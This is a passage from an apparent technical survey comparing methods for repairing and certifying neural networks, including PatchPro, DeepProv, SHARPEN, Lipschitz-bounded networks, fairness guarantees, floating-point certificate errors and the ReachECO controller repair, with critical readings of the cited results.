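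The patch switches off just beyond 0.8, and the output drops from 0.005 to −0.2. The class now changes at 0.8 only because the neighbourhood ends there. Like Provable Repair, PatchPro can therefore replace a proximity violation with a smoothness violation.

### Splitting a neighbourhood

Sometimes the bound is too loose to prove that a good patch works. In the example, the first bound only shows that g(0.4) is at least 0.4, although its true value is 1. Cutting the interval in half at 0.4 makes the bound exact on the left half, because the neuron is off there.

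PatchPro makes such cuts automatically. If ten passes of training don't bring the loss to zero, it halves up to 800 of the highest-loss pieces, each along a single input. It chooses that input by multiplying the width of each input's range by the loss's sensitivity to that input. All the pieces share one patch, and if the property holds on every piece, it holds on the whole neighbourhood.

PatchPro stops after 25 rounds, and if some loss remains, the repair has no proof. A digit image has 784 pixels, and 25 rounds can narrow the range of at most 25 of them in any one piece. Success on images therefore depends mainly on how tight the initial bounds are.

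### Repairs on digits, photographs and ACAS Xu

Chi and colleagues repaired three MNIST classifiers at radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, using 50 to 1,000 violations per repair. The table shows a typical result, for 200 violations at ε = 0.1 on the larger of two fully connected networks. The third column comes from running AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, on the repaired network.

| Method | Listed violations corrected | Neighbourhoods that withstood new attacks | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
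|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable Repair | 100% | 0% | 6.1 | 446 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0% | 0.0 | 6,801 s |
| APRNN | 100% | 0% | 27.7 | 96 s |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 15.5% | 6% | 0.7 | 23 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0 | 75 s |

Provable Repair, REASSURE and APRNN corrected every altered image on the list, but the new attacks found another violation in every neighbourhood. This is strong evidence that correcting one counterexample does little to protect the inputs around it. PatchPro corrected every listed violation in all 45 MNIST experiments, and the new attacks found no violations in the repaired neighbourhoods. PatchPro repaired 1,000 neighbourhoods in 12 to 21 minutes, while REASSURE ran out of time or memory on every set of that size.

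The comparison with adversarial training is less informative, because TRADES seems to have trained only on the images with listed violations: its running time rises roughly in proportion to their number. On CIFAR-10, the resulting networks resisted attacks on 2% to 7% of new images, whereas TRADES reaches about 57% with the full training set, according to the error rate that Rice and colleagues cite. The test is fair for an engineer who has only a few hundred images, but it doesn't show that patches work better than ordinary adversarial training.

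For MNIST, DeepPoly covers the whole calculation from pixels to scores, so zero loss is a proof. Chi and colleagues describe these repairs as provable, although their detailed results list attack tests rather than completed proofs.

This is too slow and imprecise for the larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For these networks, the patch receives the values from the layer just before the output. PatchPro estimates which values can occur by running attacks on the image, recording the values they produce at that layer and finding the smallest box that contains them. An altered image that the attacks missed may produce values outside the box.

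PatchPro still corrected every listed violation on these datasets without losing accuracy, and all the neighbourhoods withstood AutoAttack. With 1,000 violations, APRNN lowered one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by up to 82 points, to about 11%. PatchPro took about 90 minutes to repair the same number. These results are empirical, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that repairs of this kind have no guarantee, although they claim provable repair in all cases on several datasets in their abstract. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) describes a later framework, ProRepair, which aims to provide the missing guarantee by using formal analysis to construct a box of internal values.

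PatchPro also repaired φ2 on 35 ACAS Xu networks, in 21 seconds on average. It changed the advice for none of the 5,000 test inputs, whereas ART changed it for 5%, REASSURE for 85% and Provable Repair for 89%. However, φ2 covers so few encounters that a patch confined to them can hardly affect a broad sample, which makes PatchPro's result less impressive.

### Images that no proof covers

Most images a classifier receives will lie outside every listed neighbourhood. For each of these, PatchPro takes the class the original network predicts and applies all the patches for listed images of that class. Those patches were trained to raise that class's score above the others, so they usually leave the original prediction unchanged. This explains why accuracy doesn't fall and why ordinary mistakes remain.

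Chi and colleagues then attacked 10,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, the two repaired networks classified 93.4% and 88.3% of the images correctly under attack, at both 4/255 and 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 64.4% and 68.2%. The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.71% at 8/255. PatchPro appeared to beat it by almost 20 points using as few as 50 violations.

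The four figures exactly equal the original networks' accuracy on unaltered images. Chi and colleagues choose the patches by classifying the clean image, then keep those patches while the attack alters the image. But a deployed classifier normally receives only the altered image. If an attack makes the original network classify a cat as a dog, PatchPro would select the "dog" patches, which push the answer further towards "dog".

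Chi and colleagues recognise that a misclassified image may get the wrong patches. They suggest a separate method to detect attacked images and recover their correct class, but they didn't include one in these tests. The figures therefore show how well PatchPro works when it has access to the clean image, and they aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

### How much the indicator does

The patch may add little even inside the listed neighbourhoods. Once the indicator has found that an input lies in neighbourhood i, a program could return the class of image i. This would satisfy every listed local robustness property without a patch, training or a verifier.

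One of Chi and colleagues' own experiments supports this. A single patch for all the neighbourhoods on CIFAR-10 corrected only 8% to 18% of the violations, not much better than guessing among ten classes. A single patch gets no information about which neighbourhood the input belongs to. Separate patches thus seem to succeed largely because the choice of patch supplies that information, so we learn little from their success about what was wrong with the original network. On ACAS Xu, the patch itself contributes more to the repair, because φ2 doesn't specify a single answer for the whole input set.

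The proved repairs will also rarely apply in ordinary use, because a new photograph of the same cat, taken a second later, will almost certainly differ from the stored one by more than 8/255 at some pixel. The guarantee is mainly useful against someone who deliberately alters a listed image. If the radius is too large, the repair can also enforce a wrong answer, as it would for the MNIST digits that Tramèr and colleagues turned into other digits within ε = 0.3.

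Each repair makes the network larger. A linear patch for an MNIST digit has 7,850 weights and constants, so 1,000 patches add nearly eight million, and the indicator must also store the 1,000 images. For ACAS Xu, the patch is as large as the original network. On CIFAR-10, more complex patches with three hidden layers of 200 neurons did about as well as simpler ones inside the listed neighbourhoods, but on one of the two networks they lowered accuracy on other attacked images from 88.3% to between 60.0% and 87.2%. Chi and colleagues suggest that looser bounds may be the reason.

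### DeepProv: comparing neurons under attack

Other researchers try to find the neurons responsible for a violation and change only those. This could be closer to how a programmer traces a failure to a line of code. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) records which neurons are active, and how strongly, when a network processes ordinary images and attacked ones. It represents each record as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges.

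A second network learns to tell the two kinds of graph apart, which it does with 99% accuracy. DeepProv then calculates which neurons contributed most to that decision and makes one of two changes:

- If a neuron is active only on attacked images, DeepProv sets its output to zero.
- If a neuron's usual output differs between attacked and ordinary images, and it contributed strongly to the decision, DeepProv moves its output towards the typical value for ordinary images.

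DeepProv tries each change separately and scores it by adding the change in accuracy on ordinary images to the average change on attacked images. It discards changes that don't improve the total, then applies the rest in order and removes any that no longer help when combined with the others. The weights stay the same.

On an MNIST network, this raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 74.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.0%. Changing only the first layer raised accuracy under PGD to 65.8%. The procedure takes from 2 minutes to 23 hours, depending mainly on the attack.

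The method worked less well on ResNet18, a much larger network, so Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector and applied the changes only to images it flagged as attacked. Accuracy under PGD then rose from 3.1% to 63.3%. They say ordinary accuracy dropped by 1% to 2%, but in their results it fell from 87.9% to as low as 84.5%. The detector has a similar role to PatchPro's indicator, and an attacker could try to fool it too.

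These changes sometimes complement adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD was 73.4% with adversarial training alone and 92.1% with both. On ResNet18, adding DeepProv to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy from 35.2% to 45.2%, but DeepProv alone reached 63.3%.

### Whether a repair for one attack works against another

If DeepProv found the underlying cause of the violations, a repair based on one attack should also work against others. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested this with several attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step instead of PGD's many. APGD-DLR is a refined version of PGD with a different loss. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, and Square tries random changes to square patches of the image. Each row of the table shows the MNIST network after a repair based on one attack, and each column gives its accuracy under an attack.

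| Repair based on | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 6% | 4% | 4% | 41% | 38% |
| FGSM | 73% | 74% | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| PGD | 74% | 75% | 80% | 50% | 39% |
| SPSA | 71% | 72% | 88% | 25% | 28% |
| APGD-DLR | 9% | 6% | 10% | 63% | 57% |
| Square | 9% | 6% | 10% | 62% | 58% |

Five of the six attacks fall into two groups. Repairs based on FGSM, PGD or SPSA work against all three, and repairs based on APGD-DLR or Square work against both, but repairs from one group help little against attacks in the other. The repair based on SPSA makes the network more vulnerable to APGD-DLR and Square. The sixth attack, which transforms blocks of the image, falls between the two groups.

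This is evidence against a single underlying fault, at least in this network. DeepProv seems to find the neurons through which a particular kind of change reaches the output. Changing the pixels also directly causes differences in the first layer, so those differences don't show that the weights there are faulty.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figures. First, APGD-DLR should be at least as strong as PGD, yet the unrepaired network classified 41% of images correctly under APGD-DLR and only 4% under PGD, so APGD-DLR must have missed many violations. Second, Ben Hmida and colleagues appear to have tested the repairs on images made to fool the original network. A new attack that takes the repair into account could succeed more often, so Chi and colleagues' use of AutoAttack on the repaired network is a stronger test.

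The two groups could still be useful for diagnosis. An engineer with thousands of counterexamples could sort them by which repair corrects them, then look for features shared within each group. Nobody has reported trying this.

### SHARPEN: ranking neurons by their contribution

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to choose neurons. Its method, SHARPEN, uses Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A Shapley value measures how much one participant adds to a result, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join. Exact values take too long to compute for a large network, so SHARPEN approximates them with one backward pass.

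Sun and colleagues explain the method using a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network choose an attacker's preferred class. They process the same triggered image with a clean network and with the one containing the backdoor, then compare each neuron's contribution to the output:

C(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|,

where S(j) is the approximate Shapley value of neuron j. The average difference in each layer shows which layers to examine. Within those layers, SHARPEN selects the neurons with the largest differences.

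PatchPro then uses CMA-ES to search for better weights for the selected neurons. CMA-ES draws random weight changes from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. It also learns which weights to change together. Changes score higher if they leave fewer violations, and lower if they reduce accuracy, cause unusual neuron outputs or alter the weights by large amounts.

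An engineer with a clean copy of a backdoored network could use that copy instead of repairing the network, but a network with proximity violations has no clean copy because the violations are present after ordinary training. For such a network, SHARPEN presumably compares attacked images with ordinary ones, but Sun and colleagues describe this version only briefly.

They tested repairs of proximity violations using FGSM attacks aimed at one class. On CIFAR-10, with "airplane" as the target, SHARPEN cut the attack's success rate by 95.0% and accuracy by 0.66%. On German traffic signs, with the 20 km/h limit as the target, it cut the success rate by 99.8% and accuracy by 0.37%.

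An attack counts as successful only if the network outputs the target class, so a cat that the repaired network classifies as a dog counts as a success for the repair. The traffic sign result is especially hard to interpret because only about 0.5% of the images in the standard test set show the target class, a 20 km/h sign. A network that never output that class would defeat the attack completely and lose about half a percentage point of accuracy, close to the loss that Sun and colleagues report. There is no evidence that this happened, but their measure can't rule it out. On CIFAR-10, the small loss of accuracy does rule it out, because a tenth of the images show the target class, aeroplanes.

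The same measure probably explains conflicting results for CARE, an older method that uses causal analysis to find the neurons responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues found that CARE reduced the success of attacks by 90% to 96%, but Chi and colleagues found that it corrected at most 18% of violations on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. Chi and colleagues used the stronger PGD attack and counted a repair only if the network returned to its original class.

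The best evidence for SHARPEN is a comparison with other choices of neurons. When Sun and colleagues applied the same search to randomly chosen neurons, the CIFAR-10 attack's success rate fell by only 0.5%, and by 0.7% with the lowest-ranked neurons. The ranking clearly finds neurons where a change can reduce the violations, but those neurons may not have caused them. A neuron with a strong influence on the "airplane" score could be a good place to intervene even if the fault lies elsewhere. A better comparison would use neurons with an equally strong influence on ordinary images.

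Sun and colleagues tested only FGSM, so their results don't show whether the repair works against other attacks. A neuron's position also explains the error only if someone can work out what the neuron responds to. For the backdoor, they show a heatmap of one channel that responds to the main object much more strongly in the clean network than in the attacked one. They show no similar heatmap for the proximity violations.

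## Lipschitz-bounded networks: removing smoothness violations by design

Provable Repair and PatchPro can both replace a proximity violation with a smoothness violation. Engineers who need a smooth network usually build one whose output can never change faster than a chosen limit, rather than repair an existing network. A network built this way has no smoothness counterexamples.

### From a pair of inputs to a steep region

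A smoothness counterexample is a pair of inputs, a and b, whose outputs differ by more than the slope limit times the distance between them. An engineer can narrow it down by splitting the segment from a to b at its midpoint, m. The change in output from a to b can't exceed the change from a to m plus the change from m to b, so at least one half must also break the limit. Repeatedly splitting a half that breaks the limit leads to a linear region that is too steep.

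For example, suppose a rule limits the slope of the one-neuron network g(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) to 2. Between 0.4 and 0.8 its output falls from 1 to −0.2, an average slope of 3. The half from 0.4 to 0.6 has an average slope of 2, which the rule allows. The half from 0.6 to 0.8 has a slope of 4 and lies entirely where the network computes 3 − 4x.

This locates the fault better than a local robustness counterexample does, but repairing that one region achieves little. The rule covers the whole input space, which contains a huge number of regions. The output also has to stay continuous, so flattening one region either shifts the output in the regions beyond it or makes a neighbouring region steeper. REASSURE's patch for this network made a neighbouring region steeper.

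### Limiting every layer

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of research on networks with a built-in slope limit. Most designs rely on the same kind of bound as WARP, applied to every layer. Since a ReLU never moves two values further apart, the Lipschitz constant of a network with k layers is at most the product of the layers' norms (their largest stretching factors):

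‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

This product can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first layer multiplies them by 2 and 0.5 and applies a ReLU to each, and the second layer multiplies the results by 0.5 and 2. Each layer can double the length of a vector, so the product is 4. But the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling, so the outputs are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The network therefore meets a slope limit of 2, but we can't prove this from a bound of 4.

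With all four weights set to 1, the network computes the same outputs and the bound drops to 1. This is why designers constrain every layer, usually to a norm of at most 1. Otherwise the slack would multiply in a deep network, and if each of 20 layers contributed a factor of 1.5, the bound would be more than 3,000 times too large.

Many designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain them:

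- Add a penalty to the training loss that is zero only when the matrix is orthogonal. Training then gets close to an orthogonal matrix but may not reach one, so the limit isn't strict.
- Calculate the weights from other parameters with a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, such a formula can turn any number a into a rotation by the angle a, so training can change a freely.
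- Start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that each update multiplies them by a small rotation.

None of these methods uses a counterexample. Han and Kim (2025) take a more selective approach in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*. They look for the neurons that loosen a verifier's bounds the most among those that could be either on or off within a neighbourhood, judging by the width of each neuron's range and its outgoing weights. They replace the ReLU in those neurons with a straight line, which a verifier can handle exactly, and then continue adversarial training.

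Han and Kim also state that this replacement never raises the true Lipschitz constant in the neighbourhood if the line's slope is at most 1, but this isn't always true. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1. Replacing the second ReLU with a line of slope 0.5 gives a slope of 1.5 for positive x. The method can still tighten the bound that a verifier computes, and a proof depends on that bound.

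### The certified radius

As in WARP, a known Lipschitz constant, L, also gives a classifier a guaranteed safe distance around each input. Let M be the margin, the highest class score minus the second highest. The class changes only after M reaches zero. The margin shrinks most efficiently when the highest score falls and the second highest rises by the same amount, t. The margin then shrinks by 2t, while the scores move a Euclidean distance of √2·t. If the input moves a distance d, the scores move at most L·d, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·L·d. The class therefore can't change while

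d < M / (√2·L).

In the two-layer example, the input (3, 1) gets scores of 3 and 1, so M is 2. With the true constant of 1, the certified radius is 1.41, which is exactly the distance to the boundary where x₁ = x₂. With the product bound of 4, it is only 0.35. (WARP's radius has 2 in place of √2, which is slightly more cautious.)

The calculation needs only one run of the network and no verifier.

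A large margin does not by itself show that a classifier is robust, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 10. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Its training loss must also reward large margins, or the certified radii would be valid but too small to be useful.

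### How accurate these networks are

Brau and colleagues don't rank the designs, because the best choice depends on the available memory, the computing budget and the radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that their network, LipNeXt, outperforms earlier designs on nearly every measure. Its optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal. The network also replaces the sliding filters of most image networks with a one-pixel shift of some of the values, because a shift leaves distances unchanged. The largest version has two billion parameters.

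The table shows ordinary accuracy and the share of images that LipNeXt classifies correctly with a certificate at each radius.

| Images | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
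| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These radii are Euclidean distances. A distance of 36/255 could be a change of 36 brightness steps in a single value, or of about 0.65 steps in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. At 108/255, the guarantee covers every change of up to 1.9 steps per value, which is almost the whole 2/255 neighbourhood that researchers use in certified training. It also covers some larger changes to fewer values.

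This allows a rough comparison with De Palma's certified network for 2/255. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 9 points lower, but its ordinary accuracy is 11 points higher and it needs no verifier. Part of the gain in ordinary accuracy probably comes from LipNeXt's 512 million parameters and the artificial images added to its training set.

Enforcing smoothness still greatly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, where ordinary classifiers exceed 80%. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network that was 41.0% accurate and certified 22.4% of images.

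Adding parameters can lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without artificial images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which also affects adversarial training. More data does help. In a CIFAR-10 measurement that Brau and colleagues cite, doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

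The approach also doesn't suit transformers yet. An attention layer computes its weights from the same input it applies them to, so the layer's slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii. WARP avoided this problem by bounding only the last two layers of its text classifiers.

### Whether the output should be smooth

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for a smooth and accurate classifier to exist. They argued that the low accuracy is therefore not a reason to stop requiring smoothness.

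The reasoning is easy to follow with two classes. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and let the score be

½ · (distance to the nearest negative image − distance to the nearest positive image).

Moving the input by d changes each distance by at most d, so the slope of the score never exceeds 1. The score is at least r at every positive image in the dataset and at most −r at every negative image. The classifier is therefore smooth and classifies the whole dataset correctly, with a margin of at least r.

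But this classifier only memorises the dataset, and a new image may be closest to an example of the wrong class. A dataset of ordinary digits also wouldn't contain in-between digits like those Tramèr and colleagues made. The argument shows that smoothness and accuracy don't conflict on the known images, but not that training can find a smooth function that works on new ones.

The shortage of examples is probably a bigger obstacle than the network designs, as the effect of extra data suggests. Brau and colleagues also cite proofs that some types of network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate any function with the same limit, at least when there is a single output.

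Ashmore and colleagues also object that verification methods that assume smoothness are hard to assess without knowing the application, because the domain itself may contain discontinuities. The gearbox controller, for example, has to shift up at some engine speed. If the correct output jumps from 0 to 1, a network with a slope limit of 4 needs an input range of at least 0.25 to make that change. Somewhere near the threshold, its output will be wrong by at least 0.5.

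This matters less for a classifier. The class has to jump at the boundary, but the score behind it can pass smoothly through zero there and still give the right class everywhere. The only effect is a small certified radius near the boundary, which is appropriate. Smoothness is therefore a reasonable requirement for a classifier's scores. For a network whose output directly sets a valve or a steering angle, engineers first need to know whether the correct output has jumps.

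### Similar people, similar decisions

A smoothness rule is easier to defend if its distance has a clear meaning. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, express it as

d(x′, x″) ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ for all x′ and x″.

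Here x′ and x″ describe two people, d measures how different they are, and f is a probability such as the risk of default. This is van Wesel and Goodloe's definition of proximity, with d specifying what "close" means. In the simplest version, d ignores sensitive attributes such as race or gender, so two loan applicants who differ only in gender have distance zero between them. Another version learns from data which combinations of other attributes are proxies for the sensitive ones.

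A counterexample is then a pair of people whom anyone can compare. It still doesn't show which of the two got the wrong result, but the engineer can see the unfairness without knowing that.

Benussi and colleagues searched the whole input space for the worst pair. They wrote two copies of the network, one for each person, as a mixed-integer linear program and maximised the difference between the outputs. The verifier of Boeing's landing monitor could ignore the final sigmoid because it only compared one output with a fixed threshold. Here the sigmoid matters because equal gaps between scores can give unequal gaps between probabilities. Scores of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, while scores of 5 and 6 give 0.993 and 0.998. They therefore enclosed the sigmoid between upper and lower bounds made of short straight pieces. The solver had three minutes per network, and it can return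 a valid upper limit on the difference even if it stops early.

The experiments used small networks trained on four datasets to predict income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. Even when the training data left out the sensitive attributes, the limit on the difference exceeded 0.5 for every network at ε = 0.25, so two similar people could fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold. But the search covers the whole input space, so the worst pair may include a combination of attributes that no real person has.

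They then trained networks against violations. For each person xᵢ in the training data, the solver finds the similar person xᵢ* whose output differs most. The loss is

λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ*)|,

with λ equal to 1 for the first half of training and 0.5 afterwards. Unlike adversarial training, this doesn't need a label for xᵢ*, because it only pulls the two outputs together.

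Across networks with more than one hidden layer, the guaranteed limit on the difference at ε = 0.2 was on average 78,598 times smaller than for networks trained without the sensitive attributes, and 27,739 times smaller than for SenSR, an earlier fairness method that uses gradients to search for violations. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, rose slightly. Training took about three hours per network.

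Such large factors should raise suspicion. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so a factor of 78,598 means that at least one network gives similar people probabilities within about 0.000013 of each other, which is close to the solver's precision of 0.00001. Such a network is also almost flat. Two people linked by 50 steps of 0.2 would get probabilities within 0.00065 of each other. The network can be accurate only if its outputs are close to the decision threshold, or if it relies on categories, such as occupation, that put people more than 0.2 apart.

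The fairness guarantee has little practical value if the outputs cluster around the decision threshold. A bank that approves everyone below a 50% risk would still accept one of two nearly identical applicants and reject the other if their predicted risks fell on opposite sides of 50%. The guarantee limits how much the predicted probability can differ between similar applicants, but however tight that limit is, the decision still changes abruptly at the threshold.

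Researchers have continued to work on proofs of fairness. *FairQuant* (2024), for example, certifies and quantifies the fairness of neural networks.

### When rounding breaks a certificate

Proofs of Lipschitz bounds normally assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, to about seven significant digits in the usual 32-bit format. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this rounding can make a certificate false. Rounding can make the outputs for two inputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close the inputs are, so the network as executed has no finite Lipschitz constant.

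Murray tested three image classifiers with a certifier that other researchers had formally verified for exact arithmetic. A search near the decision boundary found false certificates, where an input's class changed within the certified radius. These radii were tiny, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images at the normal radii found none.

Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel. But near a million, the 32-bit format can only store multiples of 0.0625, so adding a million to 0.3 and subtracting it again gives 0.3125. The classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test digits at a radius of 0.3. The search found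 that at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9%.

Murray's fix is to demand a larger margin. The new check requires

margin > L·ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is now the largest slope of the margin itself. E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every other input within ε. The check rejected every false certificate that the searches had found.

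The stricter check lowered the share of inputs that were both correctly classified and certified. The drop was less than four percentage points for five of the six classifiers, but for CIFAR-10 the share fell from 36.0% to 17.0%. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, and CIFAR-10 photographs have many values, while the radius Murray used for them was small. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic, to measure some of the errors instead of assuming the worst case, raised the share to 27.5%.

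The check certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a concern for LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit format to save computation. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its slope limit holds then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

Ordinary software errors can also undermine certificates. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a certifier. In one demonstration, exploiting a flaw made GloRo certify 98.42% of MNIST digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. They also warn that a common way of calculating a layer's norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

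### A constraint that fixed one property out of four

Decision trees can't be smooth, because their output jumps at every split. Designers can still require monotonicity, meaning the output only rises or only falls as a given input increases. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, tested how much this constraint achieves.

Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of the ground in an earthquake, towards an open edge such as a riverbank. Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using four measurements: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open edge, slope of the ground and strength of shaking. The models had to obey four rules:

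- Groundwater: if it is more than 5 m deep, predict no spreading.
- Shaking: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- Distance: more than 2.5 km from an open edge and with weak shaking, predict no spreading.
- Flat ground: the same as the distance rule, but only where the ground is almost level.

A tree model divides the input space into finitely many boxes with a constant output in each, so a solver can check a rule everywhere. XGBoost adds up many decision trees. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up separate curves for each measurement and for pairs of measurements. Kumar trained for accuracy, then repeatedly checked for counterexamples and added constraints to address them.

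| Model | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, three measurements monotone | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, no constraints | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking monotone | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four monotone | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

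Making XGBoost monotone fixed its violations of the shaking rule but not of the other three. Monotonicity constrains only the direction of an effect, so a model can always predict lower risk for deeper groundwater and still predict a risk above 50% at 5 m for a site right beside an open edge. The last EBM failed this way, predicting a risk of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m, about 3 m from an edge.

The constraints also lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points. About 58% of the sites had no spreading, so the last EBM was only about nine points better than a model that always predicts no spreading. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from patterns specific to this earthquake that wouldn't help elsewhere, but data from a single earthquake can't show whether it did.

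The counterexamples were useful because each input is a named quantity, such as groundwater depth. Kumar traced the violation of the distance rule to a part of the input space with only four training sites, none of which had spread. The solver found this violation in 0.19 seconds, after testing a grid of 1.6 billion points had missed it. Named inputs also make a simpler repair possible for the groundwater rule, since an engineer could override the model wherever groundwater is more than 5 m deep. Kumar suggests limiting the output after training as a next step.

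## Learned controllers: tracing a failure back, or choosing another network

Kumar's models make one prediction per site, and no prediction affects the next. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes its later inputs. So a counterexample for a controller is usually a sequence of states ending in a violation, such as a collision, and the mistake may come many steps earlier. A car already going too fast to stop in time will crash even if its controller brakes as hard as it can.

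*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that traces such failures back to a point where a different action would have prevented them. ReachECO enforces rules about outcomes, such as never hitting the car in front, rather than about how similar two outputs are.

### A car that brakes too late

One of their test systems is a cruise control that follows a car driving at constant speed. Its state consists of the gap p between the cars, in metres, and the closing speed c, in metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds the controller chooses a braking strength a of up to 100 m/s² and holds it until the next decision, so

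new gap = p − 0.1c + 0.005a, and new closing speed = c − 0.1a.

With full braking, the car needs a gap of more than c²/200 to avoid a collision. Suppose the gap is 5 m, the closing speed c is 20 m/s and the controller doesn't brake.

| Time | Gap | Gap needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 m | 2 m |
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 2 m |
| 0.2 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 0.25 s | 0 m (collision) | – |

The collision follows the decision at 0.2 s, but changing that decision can't prevent it, because even with full braking the car hits the other one about 0.06 seconds later. Full braking from 0.1 s does prevent the collision. By 0.2 s, the gap is 1.5 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, and another 0.1 seconds of full braking brings the closing speed to zero with 1 m left between the cars.

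### How ReachECO searches backwards

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. In the cruise control, a cell covers roughly 2.5 m of gap and 5 m/s of closing speed. The procedure is as follows:

1. Cover all the permitted starting states with boxes. For each box, calculate a larger box that contains every state the system could reach by the next decision, and check everything it could pass through on the way. Split the new boxes at the cell borders and repeat.
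2. If no box touches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the controller is safe for that long. If the boxes at one step all lie inside those of the step before, it is safe forever.
3. Otherwise, collect the boxes that lead to an unsafe state and look for a safe alternative action in each.
4. If a box has no safe action, go back to the box it came from. Look for an action there after which every resulting box has a safe action of its own. Each step back adds one step to the future that the search has to cover.
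5. Combine the repairs. Two failures may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that fixes all of them, preferring actions close to the original ones. If no combination works, go back further.
6. Change the affected cells and resume the forward calculation from the earliest step that the change could affect.

In the example, the search fails at a gap of 1 m, steps back to 3 m and finds that braking there allows two safe steps. That may not be enough, because if the controller doesn't brake at the next decision, the gap shrinks to 0.5 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, which is exactly the distance needed to stop, and the cars touch. The forward calculation would then find a new failure and the search would start again.

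To avoid repeating work, ReachECO records states from which every option fails and treats them as unsafe from then on. For cruise controls with starting gaps of up to 30 m, this cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29 seconds. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the stopping-distance formula in advance, the time fell to 3 seconds.

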